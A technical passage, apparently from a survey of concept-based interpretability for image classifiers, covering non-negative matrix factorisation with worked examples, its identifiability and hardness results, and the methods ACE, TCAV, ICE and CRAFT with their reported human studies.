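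The first activation now has more weight on the first atom, and the second activation has more weight on the second atom. The error has dropped to 0.5625. The update of $D$ then multiplies the large entries by 1.034 and the small ones by 0.966. The atoms become about $(3.10, 0.97)$ and $(0.97, 3.10)$, so the cone widens slightly, and the error falls to 0.540.

Lee and Seung concluded that repeating these updates is guaranteed to reach a locally optimal factorisation. Gillis points out that this can fail because an entry that reaches zero stays there, since multiplying zero by any ratio gives zero, even when a positive value would lower the error. A simple repair is to reset such entries to a small positive number. The updates are also slow. Alternating non-negative least squares instead solves exactly for all of $Z$, then for all of $D$, and repeats. Hierarchical alternating least squares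 (HALS) updates one atom at a time, because the best weights for a single atom, with everything else fixed, have a closed formula. Gillis compared the methods on face photographs and text documents, giving each method the same ten random starts, and HALS found the best solutions in the time allowed.

### Coding a new activation

Once $D$ is fixed, coding a new activation $x$ means solving a non-negative least squares problem:

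$$\min_{z \ge 0} \|x - zD\|^2 .$$

This problem is convex, so the starting point doesn't matter, and the answer is unique if the atoms are linearly independent. Friedrich (2019), in *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, a lecture that shares its title with Gillis's article, gives an update for one weight at a time. In the notation used here it is

$$z_j \leftarrow \max\!\Big(0,\; z_j + \frac{(x - zD)\cdot d_j}{\|d_j\|^2}\Big).$$

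The fraction measures how much of atom $j$ remains in the part of $x$ that the current code does not reconstruct. The algorithm cycles through the atoms until the weights stop changing.

Suppose the atoms are $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$, the new activation is $x = (3,0)$, and the code starts at zero. The first weight becomes $6/5 = 1.2$, which leaves a residual of $(0.6, -1.2)$. The overlap of that residual with the second atom is $-1.8$, so the second weight stays at zero, and another cycle changes nothing. The code is $(1.2, 0)$ and the squared error is 1.8. Ordinary least squares would give the weights $(2, -1)$ with zero error. Setting the $-1$ to zero afterwards would give the code $(2,0)$, which rebuilds $(4,2)$ with a squared error of 5, because the first weight of 2 is optimal only when the second is $-1$.

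### Why the atoms tend to be parts

Suppose neuron $k$ responds to wheels and outputs zero for a crop without wheels. An exact reconstruction of this crop needs $\sum_j z_j D_{jk} = 0$. No term is negative, so every term must be zero, and every atom with positive weight on the crop must be zero at neuron $k$. Unlike in PCA, an atom used for a crop can therefore be nonzero only at neurons that are active for that crop, and an atom used for many crops can be nonzero only at neurons that are active for all of them. An approximate reconstruction can have a small positive value at neuron $k$, but this adds to the error and no other atom can cancel it.

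The zeros also follow from the conditions for an optimum. Gillis notes that at any stationary point, each entry of $Z$ and $D$ is zero or the objective's derivative with respect to it is zero. Where the unconstrained optimum would be negative, the entry is exactly zero rather than small, like the second weight in the coding example.

Non-negative matrix factorisation became famous for its results on photographs of faces. Factorising 2,429 greyscale images of 19 by 19 pixels with 49 atoms gives atoms that look like eyes, noses, moustaches and lips. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics*, also obtained facial parts with 49 atoms, from 13,232 images of 101 by 101 pixels. Each entry of these atoms corresponds to a pixel, so an atom with many zeros covers a small area of the face. When the method is applied to an activation matrix,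 each entry corresponds to a neuron, so a sparse atom involves few neurons but isn't necessarily confined to one region of the image.

The argument fails when the data contain few zeros. ReLU layers produce zeros, but average pooling can remove them, because the average of a neuron's outputs over 49 cells is zero only if all 49 are zero. If every activation is strictly positive, an atom can have a small positive weight on every neuron and still be consistent with the data.

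NMF also fails to isolate anything that is always present. Donoho and Stodden built a set of 256 small pictures of a swimmer with a fixed torso and four limbs, covering every combination of four positions per limb. NMF with 16 atoms found all 16 limb positions, but ghosts of the torso appeared in several of them. Every picture shows the left arm in exactly one of its four positions, so adding the torso to all four left-arm atoms reproduces it in every picture without increasing the reconstruction error. The same could happen with crops from a single class of photographs. If every aeroplane has sky behind it, the objective does not prevent the atoms for wings and tails from including sky.

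### Two cones for the same data

The three activations from the worked example have at least two exact factorisations:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ \tfrac13 & \tfrac13 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first factorisation uses a narrow cone with edges $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$, and the second uses the entire quarter-plane. The cone with edges $(3,1)$ and $(1,3)$ also contains all three points, as do infinitely many others between the narrow cone and the quarter-plane. The error is zero for all of them, so it can't be used to choose one. The multiplicative updates don't help either, because the ratios all equal 1 when $ZD = A$, and a run that starts from any of these exact factorisations stays there.

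Yet the two dictionaries describe the data differently. Suppose the first neuron responds to fur and the second to grass. In the narrow cone, one concept is two parts fur to one part grass, and the first crop is a pure example of it. In the wide cone, the concepts are fur and grass, and every crop is a mixture of the two. The dictionaries also fit new images differently. The wide cone represents the activation $(3,0)$, fur without grass, exactly, but the narrow one leaves the squared error of 1.8 found above.

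Donoho and Stodden show that this is a general problem for positive data. If every entry of $A$ is at least some $\varepsilon > 0$, the data lie well inside the orthant, and shrinking the orthant slightly towards its diagonal gives another cone that still contains them. Some zeros in $A$ are therefore necessary for uniqueness, but not sufficient. Semi-NMF makes the problem worse by dropping the constraint $D \ge 0$, because every cone then has a wider one around it.

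A common remedy is to add a penalty to the objective that favours sparse matrices. Gillis reports that plain NMF usually gives poor results on hyperspectral images (pictures with 100 to 200 wavelength bands), where most pixels contain only a few materials, and that people add this penalty there. The penalty breaks ties between factorisations, but the result depends on which matrix the user chooses to make sparse. In the example, the narrow factorisation has two zeros in $Z$ and none in $D$, so a preference for sparse codes favours the narrow cone. The wide factorisation has two zeros in $D$ and none in $Z$, so a preference for sparse atoms favours the wide cone.

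### When the cone is unique

The best-known condition is separability, which covers two different requirements. The first is that every concept has a pure sample, an activation that contains only that concept. The atoms are then themselves activations, up to scale. The second is that every concept has a private neuron, which responds only to that concept. The three-point example shows that neither requirement is enough alone, because the narrow factorisation meets only the first and the wide one meets only the second. A factorisation that meets both is unique. *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) calls this requirement on both factors rather strong and says that most data sets do not satisfy it.

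For image activations, a pure sample would be a crop that shows only one concept. Gillis says that separability makes no sense for whole faces, since no photograph in the collection shows only a nose. Small crops are more likely to be pure, because one might well contain only a nose. But it would still have a colour, a texture and some lighting, and if the network represents these as concepts too, the crop is not pure. Private neurons are less plausible than pure crops, since single neurons often respond to unrelated things.

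If we assume that pure samples exist, we can also require every atom to be one of the activations. The exact problem is then easy because the atoms lie along the edges of the cone that the data generate. In the example, this gives the narrow cone. The successive projection algorithm, which Gillis describes, finds such atoms quickly. It picks the longest activation, removes its direction from all the others, and repeats. The atoms come from real crops that one can look at, but they are mixtures if no crop is pure.

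Donoho and Stodden prove a uniqueness theorem for image collections that meet three conditions. Every image is a sum of parts, with each part in one of several positions. Each part has, for each of its positions, a pixel that is non-zero only when that part is in that position. The collection includes every combination of positions. Any non-negative factorisation of such a collection with one atom per part and position must recover the true parts.

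As stated, the theorem is slightly too strong. The red and blue discs and boxes from the discussion of non-negative rank follow all three rules, with colour and shape as the two parts, yet both the four neurons and the four rows are exact dictionaries of four atoms. The proof needs three linearly independent images on each face of the orthant, and here every face has only two. For example, the face without red contains only the blue disc and the blue box. The four rows are linearly dependent, so the theorem may still hold for this example if one excludes dependent atoms, but NMF itself doesn't exclude them. The rule about combinations would be hard for photographs to meet in any case, because wheels appear with roads far more often than with waves.

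A weaker condition is that the data be "sufficiently scattered", an idea that *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017) credits to Huang and colleagues. It is easiest to picture with three atoms. Rescale each code so that its weights add up to one. The codes are then points in a triangle, with a pure concept at each corner. Pure samples mean that some codes sit exactly on the corners. For sufficiently scattered codes, it is enough that their convex hull contains the circle inscribed in the triangle and that the hull's boundary meets this circle only on the triangle's sides. With $c$ atoms the circle becomes the round cone

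$$\Big\{ z \ge 0 : \textstyle\sum_j z_j \ge \sqrt{c-1}\,\|z\| \Big\},$$

which touches every face of the orthant. The corresponding theorem, as *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (2024) states it, is that an exact factorisation with $c$ equal to the rank of $A$ is unique, up to order and scale, if the rows of $Z$ and the columns of $D$ are both sufficiently scattered.

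For example, suppose six crops each mix two of three concepts in the ratio 3 to 1, with one crop for each ordered pair. No crop contains just one concept, but the six codes form a hexagon that contains the circle, so $Z$ satisfies the condition. At 2 to 1, the hexagon's short sides touch the circle, and for more even mixtures they cut through it. With two atoms, the round cone is the whole quarter-plane and the condition reduces to separability, so the three-point example still fails it.

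The inscribed circle touches each side of the triangle at its midpoint, where one concept is absent and the other two are equally strong. So for every concept, some crops must lack it completely and mix the remaining concepts in varied proportions. This is plausible if the crops come from many kinds of scene, but much less plausible if they all come from one class and share a background. The same requirement applies to neurons through the columns of $D$, so for every concept, some neurons must not respond to it. A neuron that responds to both cat faces and car bonnets is acceptable, provided that it does not respond to some other concepts.

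Checking the condition is NP-hard in general, but Gillis and Luce (2024), in *Checking the Sufficiently Scattered Condition using a Global Non-Convex Optimization Software*, do it in reasonable time on synthetic data and hyperspectral images when there are not too many atoms. One could run the same check on the codes and atoms from a vision model. If they passed, no other dictionary of the same size would give the same product $ZD$. A different product could still fit $A$ equally well, especially when the error is as large as NMF's on ResNet-50.

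### Hardness, starting points and the number of atoms

Even when a best cone exists and is unique, finding it can be hard. *On the complexity of nonnegative matrix factorization* (Vavasis, 2007) proves that deciding whether a matrix has an exact factorisation with $c$ equal to its rank is NP-hard. The proof uses a small puzzle, which is to find a triangle that stays inside the unit square and contains the points $(0,\tfrac12)$, $(1,\tfrac12)$, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac14)$ and $(\tfrac12,\tfrac34)$. Exactly two triangles work. One has the square's left side as an edge and its tip halfway up the right side, and the other is its mirror image. Each copy of the puzzle can therefore represent a choice between two options, and the proof combines many copies so that finding a factorisation would solve a logic problem already known to be hard. The puzzle is itself an NMF problem with three atoms if each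 point $(x,y)$ is replaced by the activation $(x, 1-x, y, 1-y)$, so a matrix can have two separate solutions with no others in between. *A universality theorem for nonnegative matrix factorizations* (2016) proves that the set of factorisations of a matrix can be arbitrarily complicated.

*Computing a Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2011) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for exact factorisation with any fixed number of atoms, but Gillis considers it too computationally demanding for real data. Finding the best approximation is harder. In *Strong NP-Hardness of Rank-2 Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, Vandaele (2026) proves that it is NP-hard even with two atoms, although a single best atom is easy to compute. (Colbrook had posted an AI-generated proof of NP-hardness in September 2026, but Vandaele notes that it had been verified only by AI agents, not by outside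 human reviewers.) These are worst-case results, and activation matrices may be much easier to factorise. But practical algorithms don't guarantee the best cone, and the cone they find depends on their starting point.

Users can initialise the factorisation with random numbers, the centres of a k-means clustering, a few of the activations, or the positive parts of the components of an unconstrained factorisation. Gillis says that most of these choices have no theoretical guarantees and that one may try several and keep the best result. Keeping the run with the lowest error helps avoid bad local solutions, but it doesn't help choose between cones that fit equally well, such as the narrow and the wide cone. If several starts give nearly equal errors but clearly different atoms, the data give little support for interpreting any one set.

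The user also chooses the number of atoms $c$. Adding an atom can never raise the lowest achievable error, since the new atom can get weight zero everywhere, so the error alone can't determine when to stop. Gillis lists several ways to choose $c$, including trial and error, expert knowledge, and looking at how quickly the singular values of $A$ decay (these measure how much each further unconstrained component contributes). However, the singular values indicate the rank of $A$, and a cone can need more atoms than the rank, as in the disc and box examples.

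Changing $c$ in NMF can also change every atom, so a researcher who goes from ten concepts to eleven may get eleven new ones. For the three activations above, the best single ray is $(1,1)$, with a squared error of 1, and it appears in neither of the two-atom dictionaries. In PCA, by contrast, the first ten components stay the same when an eleventh is added. For large enough $c$ the NMF problem becomes trivial, since one atom per neuron, or one per activation, fits any data exactly.

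## From clustering to factorisation: ACE, ICE and the comparison with PCA

ACE, a 2019 method for extracting concepts from image classifiers, sorts pieces of images into clusters and does not use NMF. Later work set out to improve on it, and its main successors switched to factorisation, which can describe an image region that contains two concepts at once. The evidence that people also find the factorised concepts easier to understand is more mixed than later summaries suggest.

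### TCAV: scoring a concept somebody has chosen

ACE borrows its importance score from TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. TCAV takes a concept vector $v$, such as the one a researcher gets for "striped" from example pictures, and measures whether a small step along $v$ raises the network's score for a class such as "zebra". If $h(x)$ is the class score that the rest of the network computes from an activation $x$, the sensitivity is

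$$S(x) = \nabla h(x) \cdot v,$$

and the TCAV score is the fraction of the class's images for which $S(x) > 0$. A score of 0.9 means that for 90 of 100 zebra pictures, a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score. Only the sign counts, so a concept that raises the score by a tiny amount in every picture gets a perfect 1.

Any set of pictures, even a random one, yields some vector $v$. To filter out meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues retrain the vector, typically 500 times, against different batches of random pictures. They accept the concept only if a t-test shows that its scores differ from 0.5.

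### How ACE finds concepts

TCAV can only test concepts that somebody thought of. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, automated the search for examples. They applied ACE to Inception-V3, a convolutional classifier, and 100 ImageNet classes. For each class, the procedure was as follows:

1. Take 50 training images and cut each one into 15, 50 and 80 segments with SLIC, a fast algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour. The coarse cuts tend to give objects and their parts, and the fine cuts give textures and colours.
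2. Resize every segment to the network's input size and fill the empty space with a grey of value 117.5, which Inception-V3 receives as zero.
3. Run the segments through the network and record their activations at a late layer.
4. Group the activations with k-means into 25 clusters. K-means assigns each activation to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its cluster, and repeats.
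5. Keep the 40 segments nearest to each centre and discard the others as outliers.
6. Discard clusters that are too rare. A cluster survives if its segments come from more than half of the images, or if it has more than twice as many segments as there are images. It also survives if its segments come from more than a quarter of the images and outnumber the images.
7. Compute a TCAV score for each surviving cluster, with its segments as the example pictures.

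(The size limits in step 6 must refer to clusters before trimming, since a trimmed cluster has at most 40 segments and there are 50 images.)

Some of the output matched common sense. For police vans, the tyres and the police logo were important, but the asphalt was not. For basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. The team found a jersey in 48 of the 50 basketball training images it checked.

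In the notation $A \approx ZD$, each row of $A$ is the activation of a segment, the rows of $D$ are the 25 centres, and each row of $Z$ is one-hot, with a single 1 and 24 zeros. Every segment therefore has exactly one concept, at a fixed strength, and each row of the reconstruction $ZD$ is one of the centres. Fel and colleagues used this description in 2023 to fit ACE into their common framework, and took the centres as its concept vectors. The original pipeline has a second vector for each concept, because TCAV in step 7 trains a classifier on the cluster's segments and scores the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. This direction may differ from the centre.

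### How well the clusters held up

Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to pick the image that did not belong from sets of six. On average, participants answered 14.9 of 15 questions correctly for ACE's concepts and 14.6 of 15 for concepts that people had labelled by hand. Both scores are too close to the maximum for the test to rank the two sets of concepts. ACE had already removed the segments far from each cluster centre, which also makes intruders easier to spot.

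In another test, 30 people chose the more meaningful of two groups of segments, four from one concept and four random ones from the same class. They chose the concept 95.6 per cent of the time, but agreed less on what its segments had in common. When they had to describe their choice in one word, 56 per cent on average used the most common word or a synonym of it. For one question, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head".

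To test the importance scores, the team took 1,000 validation images, assigned each segment to the most similar concept, and removed concepts in order of importance. Removing the top five made the network misclassify more than 80 per cent of the images it had got right. When the team instead started from nothing and added the top five, accuracy came "within 80%" of the original, which presumably means about four fifths of it.

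Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, object to deletion tests of this type. ACE removes a concept by painting its pixels grey, but this preserves the concept's outline, so a removed wheel leaves a grey disc. Partly grey images are also unlike the training data, so networks can behave unpredictably on them. Ghorbani and colleagues compared their results with removing concepts in random order, which damages the images in the same way. This addresses part of the objection, unless the important concepts also tend to cover more of the image.

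They also made 100 collages for each class by pasting examples of its four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. The network classified more than 80 per cent of the collages correctly for 20 of the 100 classes, and more than 40 per cent for over half of the classes. (Chance is 0.1 per cent with 1,000 classes, although the paper gives 0.001 per cent.) Zebra skin without the shape of a zebra seems to be enough for the network to predict "zebra".

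### What clustering loses

A one-hot code cannot record that a segment contains two things. Suppose a layer has one neuron for wheels and one for windows, and three segments have the activations $(4,0)$, $(0,4)$ and $(3,3)$. With two clusters, k-means groups the mixed segment with one of the pure ones, say the wheel. The centre of that cluster is $(3.5, 1.5)$, and the total squared error is 5. NMF with the atoms $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ reconstructs all three segments exactly and gives the mixed one a weight of 3 on each atom.

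Clustering also fails to separate an activation's strength from its content. For example, a strong wheel might have activation $(4,0)$, a faint wheel $(1,0)$ and a faint window $(0,1)$. The two wheels lie on the same ray but are 3 units apart, while the faint wheel and the faint window are only about 1.4 apart. K-means with two clusters therefore groups the faint wheel with the faint window, which is wrong in a layer where contrast moves activations along rays.

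The segments also cause problems. In a network with biases, an input of zero doesn't give an activation of zero, so the grey filling can influence the activation, and two segments may have similar activations only because both contain a lot of grey. Resizing turns a small patch of fur into a large one, and Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that their similarity measure works best with classifiers that tolerate changes of scale and proportion. Their results also included apparent duplicates, such as separate concepts for wavy, calm and shiny sea. The researchers could not tell whether the network distinguishes these or ACE had split one concept.

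ACE also discards most of its segments. Fifty images with 145 segments each give about 7,250, and step 5 keeps at most 1,000. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, point out that nobody can say how much of the network's behaviour the explanation has lost, because one cannot reconstruct a prediction from the clusters.

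### Deep Feature Factorization

Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018) applied NMF to the activations of a trained network a year before ACE, in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*. They passed whole images, rather than segments, through a convolutional network and treated every cell of the last feature maps as a sample. For $n$ images with maps of $h$ by $w$ cells and $p$ channels, $A$ has $n \cdot h \cdot w$ rows and $p$ columns. Each column of $Z$ contains one atom's weight in every cell of every image. Arranging these weights back into grids gives a heat map per image that shows where the atom is present.

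The number of atoms determined how finely the method divided the objects. In a set of photographs of a gymnast, a single atom covered most of her body. Two atoms separated her midsection from her limbs, three separated her arms from her legs, and a fourth covered the beam. Collins and colleagues interpret this as a hierarchy of clusters in the network's activations. Changing the number of atoms in NMF can change all of them, so nesting is not guaranteed, and its appearance here suggests some structure in the data. The pattern held for sets of as few as five images, and for subjects like pyramids that are not among the network's training labels.

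Adding atoms did not always produce more parts that a person would name. With three atoms for motorbikes, two divided the wheels into top and bottom halves. With four, one picked out people, who appear in 60 per cent of the motorbike pictures.

The main benchmark result came from the PASCAL VOC 2007 dataset, where the task is to draw a box around the object shared by a set of images. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box by more than half of the area the two cover together. The method got 42.9 per cent right, or 43.5 with a step that sharpens the heat maps, against 42.0 for the best earlier method. However, this experiment used only one atom. The best single-atom approximation of a non-negative matrix can always be chosen non-negative, even when negative numbers are allowed, so the sign constraint had no effect on the optimum. The result supports using feature maps to locate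 objects, but it does not favour NMF over an unconstrained factorisation without centring.

The recipe is still in use. *Segmentation by Factorization* (2024) applies it to models for medical tissue images and extends it to the tokens of vision transformers. The paper explicitly assumes that the activations are non-negative.

### ICE: factorise, then invert

Zhang and colleagues combined the two lines of work in ICE. Like ACE, ICE aims to explain a class through a few concepts with importance scores, but it applies a matrix factorisation, preferably NMF, to feature-map cells instead of clustering segments with k-means. For a new image, ICE keeps the dictionary fixed and solves only for the code.

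Working on the last feature maps makes the importance of a concept easy to compute. ResNet-50 averages these maps over their 49 cells and applies a linear classifier, with a weight vector $w$ and a bias $b$ for each class. Write each cell's activation as its reconstruction plus a residual $u$, and let bars denote averages over the cells. The class score is then

$$\sum_j \bar z_j\,(w \cdot d_j) \;+\; w \cdot \bar u \;+\; b .$$

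Atom $j$ has importance $w \cdot d_j$, which is the same for every image, and contributes $\bar z_j (w \cdot d_j)$ to the score of a particular image. The term $w \cdot \bar u$ is the part of the score that the concepts do not account for. In earlier layers the sensitivity varies from image to image, so ICE averages it, and the importance scores are less exact.

Zhang and colleagues also inverted the factorisation to test the whole explanation. They replaced $A$ with $ZD$, ran the remaining layers, and compared the predictions with the original ones. They called the agreement fidelity and measured it as both the share of images that keep their predicted label and the relative change in the score of the true class. They tested two versions of ResNet-50, one for the 1,000 ImageNet classes and one for the 200 bird species of the CUB dataset, with 5 to 50 atoms per class.

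PCA had the highest fidelity and clustering clearly had the lowest. NMF was close behind PCA, but the gap widened as the number of atoms grew. Using the simplified model itself as a classifier, with 30 or more atoms from PCA or NMF, lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 per cent.

Clustering is less restrictive in ICE than in ACE, so its last place in ICE's comparison is more informative. Each cell still has exactly one concept, but an image has 49 cells, and averaging their one-hot codes gives the proportion of cells in each cluster. These proportions are non-negative and add up to one, so the reconstructed average lies in the convex hull of the cluster centres. Clustering lost more information than NMF even though it allowed mixtures at the image level.

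### The human study

To find out which concepts people understand, Zhang and colleagues recruited 157 participants online and split them into nine groups, one for each combination of three networks and three methods. Each participant saw five practice images and then 15 test images. Each image had one region highlighted, and the participant had to pick the matching concept from five candidates from the same class, each illustrated by five example images. The team excluded anyone who scored below 20 per cent, the rate expected from random guessing. The figures are the average percentages of correct answers.

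| Network and dataset | NMF | Clustering | PCA | p-value, NMF against clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4 | 66.3 | 37.8 | 0.159 |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6 | 44.8 | 40.0 | 0.019 |
| ResNet-50, CUB birds | 81.1 | 78.6 | 57.0 | 1.00 |

NMF beat PCA in all three cases, with p-values below 0.001. It beat clustering significantly only on Inception-V3. Zhang and colleagues conclude that NMF's concepts are at least as interpretable as those from clustering. They also say that clustering beats PCA, but on Inception-V3 the difference was not significant (p = 0.754).

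Participants also described each concept in one or two words, and the team measured how similar the descriptions were. On this measure, NMF and clustering did not differ significantly in any setting, and PCA was significantly worse only on the bird dataset. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their understanding. On ResNet-50 with ImageNet, those who saw PCA concepts reported the same confidence as those who saw NMF concepts, 78 per cent, but gave about half as many correct answers.

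The clustering condition, labelled the ACE baseline, applies k-means to feature maps, so the study doesn't compare ICE with ACE as Ghorbani and colleagues built it. Participants also saw only images with high positive scores as examples of each concept. A PCA component contrasts a positive end with a negative one, so part of PCA's poor result may come from showing only the positive end rather than from the components.

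*Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (Mutahar and Miller, 2022) keeps ICE's non-negative concepts but replaces the linear scoring with a decision tree. This version did better than ICE in the paper's own human study.

Later papers classify ICE differently. Rocchi and colleagues list it under PCA's constraint, $DD^\top = I$, which requires perpendicular atoms of length 1. Fel and colleagues (2023) list it under both PCA and NMF. ICE's framework accepts either, but the paper recommends the non-negative version in its title and conclusion. Reconstructions lie in a linear span with PCA and in a cone with NMF.

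### The 2023 comparison

*A Holistic Approach*, by Fel and colleagues, contains the broadest early comparison of the three factorisations and is the source of the PCA and NMF errors quoted earlier. Each cell of the table gives results for the three networks in the order EfficientNetV2, ResNet-50, MobileNetV2.

| Measure | PCA | k-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reconstruction error (lower is better) | 0.60 / 0.54 / 0.73 | 0.72 / 0.66 / 0.84 | 0.63 / 0.57 / 0.75 |
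| Sparsity (higher is better) | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.95 / 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.68 / 0.44 / 0.64 |
| Instability across subsets (lower is better) | 0.41 / 0.38 / 0.43 | 0.07 / 0.08 / 0.04 | 0.17 / 0.14 / 0.16 |
| Distance between distributions (lower is better) | 0.47 / 0.17 / 0.24 | 0.46 / 0.21 / 0.33 | 0.38 / 0.21 / 0.24 |
| Distance to nearest real activation (lower is better) | 2.44 / 0.36 / 0.16 | 1.76 / 0.29 / 0.15 | 1.98 / 0.29 / 0.15 |

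NMF reconstructs activations slightly worse than PCA but much better than k-means. Its codes are sparser than PCA's but less sparse than k-means codes. Fel and colleagues therefore recommend it as a compromise, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeats the recommendation.

The paper defines sparsity as the share of non-zero weights, but the figures it reports must be the share of zeros, because k-means scores 0.95 and its one-hot code has only one non-zero weight per image. That score implies about 20 concepts. NMF's 0.44 on ResNet-50 then means that an average image uses about 11 of the 20, which is a lot for a code meant to list the parts of a picture. On EfficientNetV2 the number is closer to six.

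To measure instability, the team extracted concepts from different subsets of 1,000 images, paired the most similar atoms and compared their directions. PCA did badly, but the measure may be unfair to it. Atoms from NMF are non-negative, as are averages of non-negative activations, and activations from a single class are already similar. Even wrongly paired atoms can therefore point in similar directions. PCA's components are perpendicular, so a wrong pairing increases the measured instability much more.

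The distance between distributions measures whether the reconstructions as a whole are spread out like the real activations. K-means places every reconstruction at one of a few centres, which keeps each one near real data but makes them less spread out. NMF was best on this measure for EfficientNetV2 and PCA for ResNet-50, and the two tied for MobileNetV2.

Fel and colleagues give another reason to avoid PCA when all the images come from one class. PCA finds directions in which the activations vary. A dog's head that appears in every picture of a dog varies little, so PCA may have no component for it even though it matters for the classification.

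Clustering and NMF are more closely related than the table suggests. If $Z$ has no negative entries and its columns are perpendicular, the dot product of any two columns is a sum of non-negative terms that equals zero, so no row can have positive weights in both. Each activation therefore uses at most one atom, as in k-means, but can scale it freely. (Fel and colleagues place the perpendicularity condition on the dictionary, where it would instead stop two atoms from sharing a neuron.) Without this condition on $Z$, an activation can combine several atoms, and the atoms' separate rays become the edges of a cone.

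### Later results

More recent results do not all favour NMF. *Interpretable 3D Neural Object Volumes for Robust Conceptual Reasoning* (2025) compares the same three methods, with 20 concepts each, inside a classifier that represents objects as three-dimensional volumes. Accuracy was almost identical (99.36 per cent for k-means, 99.39 for PCA and 99.25 for NMF). The paper adopts k-means because it did best on a measure of faithfulness where lower is better, scoring 0.32 against 0.39 for PCA and 0.83 for NMF. These features belong to a model of an object's shape, so the ranking may not carry over to ordinary feature maps.

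*From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) also returns to clustering. It uses bisecting k-means, which repeatedly splits a cluster in two, instead of a sparse autoencoder because bisecting k-means offers a better trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. The cluster centres are averages of real activations, so a researcher can check a concept by looking at the image regions nearest to its centre. Fel and colleagues extended the comparison of dictionaries to sparse autoencoders in *Archetypal SAE*, which also ties atoms to real data, but does so because learned dictionaries are unstable.

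*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) keeps the clusters but describes each one by its main directions of variation, so a concept becomes a subspace instead of a single vector. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) combines these subspaces with image segments from a modern segmentation model. A masking scheme helps the network ignore everything outside the segment, which addresses the problem with ACE's grey filling. In studies with human participants, Grobrügge and colleagues report explanations that are more precise and reliable than those from existing methods.

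Kumar and Ahuja raise a more basic doubt about ICE's fidelity test. They argue that an explanation built from random concepts should score worse than a real one, and report that earlier reconstruction-based measures, including ICE's, fail this check. One reason may be that dictionaries with entirely different atoms can produce the same reconstruction, and therefore the same predictions. Fidelity can show that the atoms together preserve what the classifier needs, but not that the network uses any single atom as a concept.

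Their alternative predicts the scores of all classes with a linear formula that uses both the concepts and their stated importance, so wrong importance scores also count against an explanation. By this measure, many methods with convincing pictures were not faithful to the model.

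## CRAFT: recursive factorisation, concept importance and concept maps

CRAFT keeps ICE's non-negative factorisation but applies it to crops of images instead of single feature-map cells. It adds a procedure for splitting concepts that are hard to interpret, an importance score that needs no gradients, and heat maps that show where in an image a concept occurs.

### From crops to codes

CRAFT explains one class at a time. For the class "chain saw", Fel and colleagues start with the images that the network labels "chain saw", whether or not the label is right. They want to understand the network, including its mistakes, rather than the people who labelled the data. They cut random crops from these images and resize each one to the network's input size. Rectangular crops don't need the grey filling that ACE uses, and they are fairly ordinary inputs for modern networks, whose training often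 includes cropped and mixed images.

The chosen layer divides the network into a lower part, which turns a crop into an activation $x$, and an upper part, which computes a class score $h(x)$. In a convolutional network, CRAFT averages each feature map over its cells, so every crop contributes one row to $A$. It assumes that $A$ has no negative entries and factorises it by NMF, with 25 atoms in all the paper's experiments. People interpret an atom by looking at the crops with the largest weights on it. For "chain saw" in a version of ResNet-50, these crops seemed to show the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

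A new image, cropped or whole, gets its code by non-negative least squares with $D$ fixed.

Fel and colleagues criticise ICE for finding concepts tied to a position, for example by separating grass at the bottom of an image from grass at the top. This criticism is hard to reconcile with ICE's method, which uses one dictionary for all cells and an objective that does not depend on their positions. A clearer difference is that CRAFT averages over a whole crop, so one row can combine features from several cells.

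As a check, the team ran CRAFT on a ResNet-50 with random weights. The concepts it found depended mainly on colour, so cropping and factorising alone do not explain the engine and blade concepts.

### Splitting a concept at an earlier layer

A classifier has to separate its classes with linear boundaries at the last layer. Fel and colleagues make the common assumption that networks do this by gradually merging the activations of all images in a class, known as neural collapse. Two parts of a parachute might have clearly different activations halfway through the network and nearly parallel ones near the end. A cone fitted to the late activations is then so thin that its edges are hard to tell apart, and a single atom may cover crops that look unrelated.

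When a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT returns to an earlier layer. It selects the 10 per cent of crops with the largest weights on the concept's atom, records their activations at the earlier layer, and factorises those activations with NMF. Each new atom is a sub-concept. The recursion divides the crops that contain the concept rather than the concept vector. The sub-concepts don't add up to the original atom because their entries refer to different neurons. A person has to decide which concepts to split and how far back to go.

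Seventy-three volunteers, 36 of whom worked in machine learning, tested the recursion. In one task, they saw five crops from one class and had to find the one that came from a different concept, so guessing would give 20 per cent. The experts found it in 70.2 per cent of trials with the original concepts and 74.8 per cent with sub-concepts, not a significant difference (p = 0.18). The non-experts found it in 61.1 per cent with the original concepts and 67.0 per cent with sub-concepts (p = 0.043). In another task, participants saw a crop next to two groups of crops, one from its concept and one from its sub-concept, and chose the group it fitted better. Experts and non-experts both chose the sub-concept about three times out of four.

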